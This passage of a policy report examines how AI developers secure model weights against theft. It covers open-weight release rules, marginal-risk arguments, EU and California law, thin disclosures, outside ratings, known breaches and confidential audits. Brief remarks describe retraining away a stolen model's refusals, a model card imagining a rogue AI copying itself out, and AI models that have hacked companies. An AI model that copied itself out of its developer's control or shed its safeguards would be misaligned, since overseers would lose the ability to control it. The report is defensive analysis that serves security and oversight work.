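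Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). This could be a valuable check on the chief AI officer, who currently approves deployments. For open weights, the board's review is useful only if it happens before publication.

### Amazon and G42

Amazon's framework addresses open release far less directly. Amazon promises extra security for a model above a threshold, which it couldn't provide if it had published the weights, so it presumably has to keep such a model closed.

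So it matters how Amazon tests models like Ergo. Its two published framework evaluations cover only Nova models and would be a poor pattern to follow. Nova Premier was tested with some safeguards on, which makes some sense for a model behind Amazon's interface but very little for one that users can retrain. Amazon responded to a worrying result for Nova 2.0 Lite with better filters and monitoring, but it can't add either to a copy of Ergo on someone else's computer.

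G42 has the simplest rule of the nine developers. It describes its lowest security level as suitable for models with no significant security risks and "potential for open-source release". Level 2 requires G42 to keep a model's weights away from malicious people, so publishing the weights of a model that needs level 2 would break that requirement. G42 therefore uses the same judgement to decide whether a model needs guarding and whether it may be open.

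The weak point is G42's presumption that a model belongs at level 1 if it does worse on benchmarks than another company's safe model. Two models with similar scores may respond very differently to retraining, for instance because one developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data and the other only taught its model to refuse. G42 could fix this by fine-tuning a model before applying the presumption to an open release.

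### Is a model worth stealing if a similar one is free?

Someone who wants a powerful model can often download one instead of stealing one. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated a longer gap in hacking ability, of six to seven months in October.

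Many thieves would do better to wait than to steal a model. Criminals of the kind that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop might spend several months on the theft, and by then a model about as good might be available for free. On this argument, which people often call marginal risk, the danger of a theft is only what the stolen model adds to what anyone can already get.

Distillation strengthens the argument, because a rival can use it to copy much of a closed model's ability without breaking into the developer's systems. US agencies say six Chinese firms have done this. Even heavy spending on weight security does not prevent this kind of copying.

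The argument is convincing for models that are less capable than open-weight ones. If Naver trained a model that was worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at everything, stealing it would hurt Naver's business but hardly make the world more dangerous. The argument is much weaker for the leading models.

A lead of a few months can be valuable. If a new model is much better at finding flaws in software, its developer can use the lead to help other companies fix them before criminals have a similar model. A thief who takes the weights on the first day eliminates that head start. Leading companies release new models so often that there is nearly always one far enough ahead to be worth stealing. Good security takes about a year to build, so a company has to keep it in place permanently.

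Raschka's figures also compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Companies have stronger models in testing, sometimes for months before launch. A thief inside a company's network could steal one of these and gain a longer lead than the figures suggest.

Average scores may not show how far behind a model is in the abilities that matter most. A model could be three months behind in general but much further behind at designing a virus, particularly if its developer had removed dangerous material from the training data. Epoch AI's figure for hacking is about twice Raschka's general one, which shows that the gap can vary by field, though the two groups measured it differently.

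Distillation is also a poor substitute for theft when the attacker wants dangerous knowledge, because the attacker sees only the answers the developer lets through. If the model refuses questions about nerve agents and a filter blocks any answers that get past the refusals, the collected answers will contain little on the subject. Someone with the weights can train the refusals away and ask directly. In some cases distillation threatens a company's commercial lead more than theft does, but theft remains the greater weapons risk.

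Using open models as the standard also allows danger to increase with each release. Suppose a developer publishes a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the best open one. That model then becomes the standard for the next developer, who publishes something slightly more dangerous again. After ten such releases, the open models may be far more dangerous than anyone would have agreed to publish at the start. Microsoft, which compares its models with open ones when it rates them, would need less security at each step. A fixed danger level, like G42's thresholds, avoids this.

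### How the law treats published weights

The security commitment in the EU Code of Practice doesn't cover any model less capable than one already available for download, which is a version of the marginal-risk argument.

As a result, one company's release can reduce what another has to secure. Cohere signed the Code. If it trained a model advanced enough to count as a systemic risk but less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the commitment wouldn't cover that model's weights. This exemption is usually sensible, because a thief could download Kimi instead, but it is risky if the two models have different strengths. Cohere's model might be worse at programming and general reasoning but better at virology, and a company in that position would be tempted to call its model less capable overall.

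The AI Act has a separate exception for open-source models, which spares their developers some documentation. Kitson explains that the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which have to meet all the requirements whatever their licence. Muse Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, which sets some commercial conditions, so it may not count as open source under the Act. It is also large enough that regulators might consider it a systemic risk.

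If they do, Meta has to give the model "adequate" cybersecurity under Article 55, even though it has already published the weights. The Code ends this duty at publication, but Meta refused to sign the Code. The AI Office would probably read the Act the same way, since otherwise the Act would implicitly forbid open release. It could still ask how Meta protected the weights before October and how it decided that publication was safe.

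The same reasoning probably explains why California's SB 53 covers only the protection of "unreleased" weights. A duty to prevent the unauthorised transfer of all weights would make little sense for files that a developer has published for anyone to copy. The clause therefore stops covering Muse Spark Open on the day Meta publishes its weights, but continues to cover any frontier model that Meta keeps closed, such as Muse Wonder.

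SB 53's clause on unauthorised modification covers only unreleased weights, and the Code's security commitment has ended by the time weights are published. Neither would cover an attacker who replaced the official download with a sabotaged version, though ordinary computer crime law probably would. Meta's own framework handles such tampering better, because its baseline controls against tampering apply to the frontier models it releases.

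### Zuckerberg's case for openness

In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published alongside Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg argues that secrecy has its own dangers and calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He considers it a mistake to treat AI as so dangerous that only a few institutions may control it, because people who hoped an absolute power would look after them have historically been disappointed. On this view, even perfectly secured weights don't keep people safe if the company or government that holds them can't be trusted.

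He made a more practical safety argument in 2024, which Time summarised. He expects open models to cause less accidental harm because more people can examine and improve them, as has happened with open-source software. For deliberate harm, he expects governments and large companies to stop less sophisticated attackers by using their own AI with far more computing power, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation.

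Zuckerberg also thinks that secrecy won't keep powerful models out of foreign hands. Chinese companies already publish strong models, and in his view restricting access to them doesn't work, so the United States should aim to have the best open models itself. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also defends distillation, because he wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But his rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

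The argument about policing works best for hacking. A hospital can use the same open model as its attackers to find the weak points in its network, and once it fixes them, the attackers can't use them. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future similarly told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open systems is important for protecting things like voting and benefits systems. But he also thought that only Meta would gain if everyone used its models, and he wanted support for open AI beyond corporate interests.

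The argument that greater computing power lets defenders stop attackers is much weaker for biological weapons. A government with a thousand times more computing power than a terrorist group still can't vaccinate a population overnight, and the group has to succeed only once. A general argument about power therefore can't settle whether open weights are safe, because that depends on what a particular model can do.

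Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development. He pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. His objection also applies to closed models, since the hacking happened without anyone stealing or publishing weights, though a company can at least shut down a model that runs only on its own servers.

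*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a post on a personal blog, rejects the choice Zuckerberg offers between control by a few institutions and distribution to everyone. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, or make companies pay when their products cause harm. This is a good reply to the claim that only open weights can prevent concentrated power, but it doesn't answer his point that laws depend on governments, which may misuse a technology that only they and a few companies hold.

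Zuckerberg has never promised to publish everything. According to Fortune (2025), he said in 2024 that it might not be safe to open a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly. In a more recent podcast he suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret, yet Meta now does this with Muse Wonder, partly for security reasons. Meta's practice is easier to defend than publishing every model or none, but the company hasn't published a rule for when a closed model becomes safe enough to open. If it simply opens each model once a better one replaces it, it will be releasing models because of their age, which doesn't make them less dangerous.

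## Can outsiders tell whether the promises are kept?

Outsiders mostly can't tell. A developer can write a lot about its security without revealing whether a thief would succeed, and the experts who rate developers have little other information. Security incidents are stronger evidence, but the publicly known ones at these companies mostly involved emails, access keys and documents rather than model weights.

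### What do the developers disclose?

Meta's framework requires every preparedness report to summarise weight security. In its April 2026 report on Muse Spark, which runs to more than 150 pages, Meta covers the subject with a list of five practices:

- It keeps a central inventory of where the weights are and looks for copies that are missing from it.
- It gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stronger controls to higher scores.
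- It limits who can read or change the weights.
- A central team watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft.
- Intelligence staff study likely attackers.

The first two tell outsiders something new. An inventory sensibly addresses RAND's warning about forgotten copies. The sensitivity scores suggest that Meta uses more levels of protection than the three in its framework, and that it applies them during training, a stage the framework is vague about. But Meta doesn't publish the scale or Muse Spark's score, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it guards a checkpoint that could help someone build a biological weapon.

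Meta is far more precise about refusals than about security. It reports that the version of Muse Spark in its products refused 98.0% of the dangerous biology questions in one test and 99.4% of the questions about chemical weapons in another. It could have given similar figures for security, such as how many people can copy the weights or how quickly its staff detected a simulated theft.

The missing figures matter because Meta's safety case depends on them. Meta tested Muse Spark on the assumption that users cannot access the weights, so its conclusion that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower" holds only as long as nobody steals the weights.

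Meta has promised to report "any relevant incidents during development or deployment" if it tries out a future frontier model on some users before the full release. If Meta counts security breaches as relevant, a later report that mentions none will be better evidence that none occurred than the April report is.

Microsoft describes its weight security most fully in its answers to the G7 questionnaire, which Amazon also completed. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, applies stricter controls to highly capable models, and gives staff access only when they need it. It also reported that it has a team that looks for insider threats, and that its simulated attacks always assume the attacker already has inside access. Microsoft doesn't mention an insider-threat programme in its framework, so its security is probably better than a reader of the framework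 would think.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) contains many figures, including more than 100 operations in 2025 by the company's AI Red Team, which imitates attackers to find weaknesses, and nearly 2,500 reviews of AI products and features in the year to June 2026. These figures show how much work Microsoft did, but not how many of the operations targeted weights, if any, or whether the testers succeeded.

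Microsoft also writes that the 2026 changes to its framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". One of those changes added the sentence that made RAND's levels a benchmark. Either Microsoft was already using the levels without mentioning it, or the new sentence made no difference to how it protects weights.

In its answers to the questionnaire, Amazon mentions the tests that METR and Nemesys Insights ran on Nova Premier's abilities, but neither organisation tested whether someone could steal the model. SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without its usual restrictions, and they confirmed SpaceXAI's own results on the model's hacking ability.

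xAI's earlier documents contain little about theft either. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described how the company launched its leading model that July with no safety report at all. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, the same day as the framework in which xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state thief. The card deals with abuse by users, worrying tendencies in the model and dangerous abilities. It brings up stolen weights when it imagines a rogue AI copying itself out. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a similar scope, with malicious use, loss of control and dangerous abilities as its subjects.

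In these accounts of their security, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't state a RAND level they have reached, describe an outside attempt to steal weights, or report a failure. Microsoft comes closest to citing an outside test, with assessments of its products under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Like xAI's SOC 2 evaluations, these assessments don't show how skilled a thief the company could stop.

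### What do outside ratings measure?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI companies, but only two, Meta and xAI, are covered here. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Meta replied, but xAI isn't listed among the companies that did. Seven independent experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

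| | Meta | xAI | Best of the nine (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D+ | F | C+ |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 1.32 | 0.65 | 2.66 |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D | B- |

None of the 37 indicators is specifically about weight security. The nearest one covers bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The experts may have considered security when they graded how companies treat risks, but a reader can't separate it from the rest of the grade. The institute has a category for what companies have done, rather than promised, to test for dangerous capabilities, but no comparable category for security.

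A company's general grade can improve while its promise about weights gets weaker. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute praised its revised framework for describing risks and threats in more detail. But in the same revision, Meta dropped its limits on who could access the weights of its most dangerous models.

xAI's grade is out of date in one respect, because the company replaced its framework 27 days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The experts couldn't have taken the new Security Goal into account. Their main complaint was that xAI had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about deployment. The institute also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't match their companies' conduct. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

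Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded only the text of the twelve frameworks published by late 2025. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

This method can expose a weak argument. G42, for example, scored 10% for showing that its measures would be enough, which is a reason not to rely on its impressive list of attackers. But the method can't detect whether a company protects its weights better than it describes, or describes controls it doesn't have. Amazon could raise its score by adding a paragraph about attackers without changing its security, and a company with an excellent framework could keep its score even if it left its weights on an unprotected server.

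### What do the known incidents show?

Weights for a Meta model leaked before any of these frameworks existed. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. According to The Verge, somebody posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan about a week later, and copies spread quickly.

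The most likely source of the leak was someone who had received the files legitimately. The usual promises cover hackers and staff access, so they would have done little to stop a leak by an outside recipient. Meta's current framework refers to external parties, a term broad enough to include a dishonest recipient. The same danger exists whenever a developer gives others copies of unpublished weights, as Cohere does when customers run its private models on their own machines. Meta had sent the files out itself, so the leak provides almost no evidence about the security of its servers.

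The best-documented intrusions by states happened at Microsoft. In July 2023 the company disclosed that a group based in China had been reading customers' email since May. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to recognise genuine logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated and reported in April 2024 that the group had accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

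The board called the intrusion preventable and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The State Department had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. When the board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by a group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had broken in the previous November and taken emails from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. Microsoft said at first that it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the group had since used what it found to get into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. Microsoft didn't report any loss of model weights.

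Neither intrusion broke a promise in Microsoft's framework, which the company published a year later and doesn't name states as attackers. Microsoft told the G7 that it tracked 160 state attackers in 2023, and the two intrusions show that such groups will put real effort into attacking the company. Security that stops only criminals and insiders would therefore not protect against a kind of attacker Microsoft has already faced.

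These breaches are weak evidence of how well Microsoft would protect a model's weights now. The stolen key, like weights, was among the company's most valuable secrets, and Microsoft failed to protect it. But a key is tiny and can leave a network in an instant, whereas terabytes of weights take time to copy. Microsoft has also had time to improve. It began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, the month the Russian group got in.

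xAI's problems began with carelessness. On 1 May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a private access key on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Researchers at the security firm GitGuardian found that the key opened at least 60 private or customised models, some of them apparently made to work with data from SpaceX and Tesla. They had warned the employee at the beginning of March, and the key still worked at the end of April. In July, Krebs reported that an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had exposed another key, which opened about 50 xAI models.

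According to Krebs, the keys let people use the models. He didn't report that anyone could have copied the weights with them, and the systems that answer questions may be well separated from those that store the weights. Still, the first key is a bad sign for a company that would soon claim it could stop a motivated criminal, because finding the key took no criminal skill and xAI left it active for about two months after the warning.

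On 28 August 2025, eight days after making that claim, xAI sued a former engineer. According to Reuters, the company alleged that he copied trade secrets about Grok in July, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The reported allegations concern confidential files, not weights. If they are true, an employee got valuable material past xAI's controls weeks before the company declared its protection of "critical model information" sufficient. xAI's framework didn't mention insiders until June 2026.

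All these incidents happened at three companies, but the other six aren't necessarily safer. Microsoft's customers include governments that investigate when their email is stolen, and journalists follow Musk's companies closely. A break-in at a small developer could easily go unreported.

### Has anyone stolen weights since?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case of outright theft as of December 2025. Meta doesn't mention a theft in its April 2026 list of security practices, and neither does SpaceXAI in its August model card.

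The lack of public cases is only slightly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice the theft. A company that did notice might not have to report it, even in California. A state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly. If a gang tried to sell one, outsiders would probably hear about it, so the lack of public cases is better evidence against thefts by criminals than against thefts by intelligence agencies.

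### Could an audit prove security without giving it away?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private, since a full description of their defences would help attackers. Meta gives this reason for not describing all of Muse Spark's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Even a brief announcement that a company had reached only SL2 would show criminal gangs where to try first.

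Companies also keep quiet for reasons that have more to do with their own interests. Customers may leave a developer that admits a weakness, and investors may sue one whose claims turn out to be false. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company is keeping quiet to protect its weights or its reputation.

Some facts are much more sensitive than others, though. A thief could use a list of the servers that hold the weights, the names of the people who can read them, or a description of an unfixed flaw. But a thief would gain very little from learning that a named firm checked the company's security against criminal gangs in March and the company passed.

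A confidential audit could keep the first kind of information private and publish the second. The company and the auditor would first agree on a standard, such as RAND's controls for SL3, and on which systems to examine, which should include the training cluster, any copies in a partner's cloud, and versions of the model without safety training. The auditor would then inspect the access lists and logs, interview staff, and have skilled testers try to copy out a harmless file as large as the real weights.

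The company's board and a regulator would get the full findings. Europe's AI Office already receives such details from companies that sign the Code of Practice. The public would get one page giving the auditor's name, the attacker and controls used as the standard, the systems and dates covered, the result, and the number of serious faults not yet fixed. If the testers found a dangerous flaw, the company could fix it before publishing the page.

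This would work best for RAND's lower levels. At SL4 and above, the auditor would need testers who could convincingly imitate an intelligence agency, and would probably need help from government specialists.

G42's promised annual audits would come closest to this, but they would cover its whole framework and the results might stay private. The Future of Life Institute says developers' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits" and recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

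An audit can also miss things. Microsoft's cloud services already had outside security certifications when the Chinese group got into customers' email. A stricter audit that included an attempted theft would be better evidence, but it would still cover only the systems the auditor examined and the period of the audit. An auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays it, which regulators could reduce by approving the firms allowed to do the work.

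Between audits, employees are the people most likely to notice a broken promise. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy over the past year, partly to cover concerns about AI. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written policy as reasonable but criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. That enforcement might make a Meta engineer hesitate to report colleagues for copying weights to their laptops.
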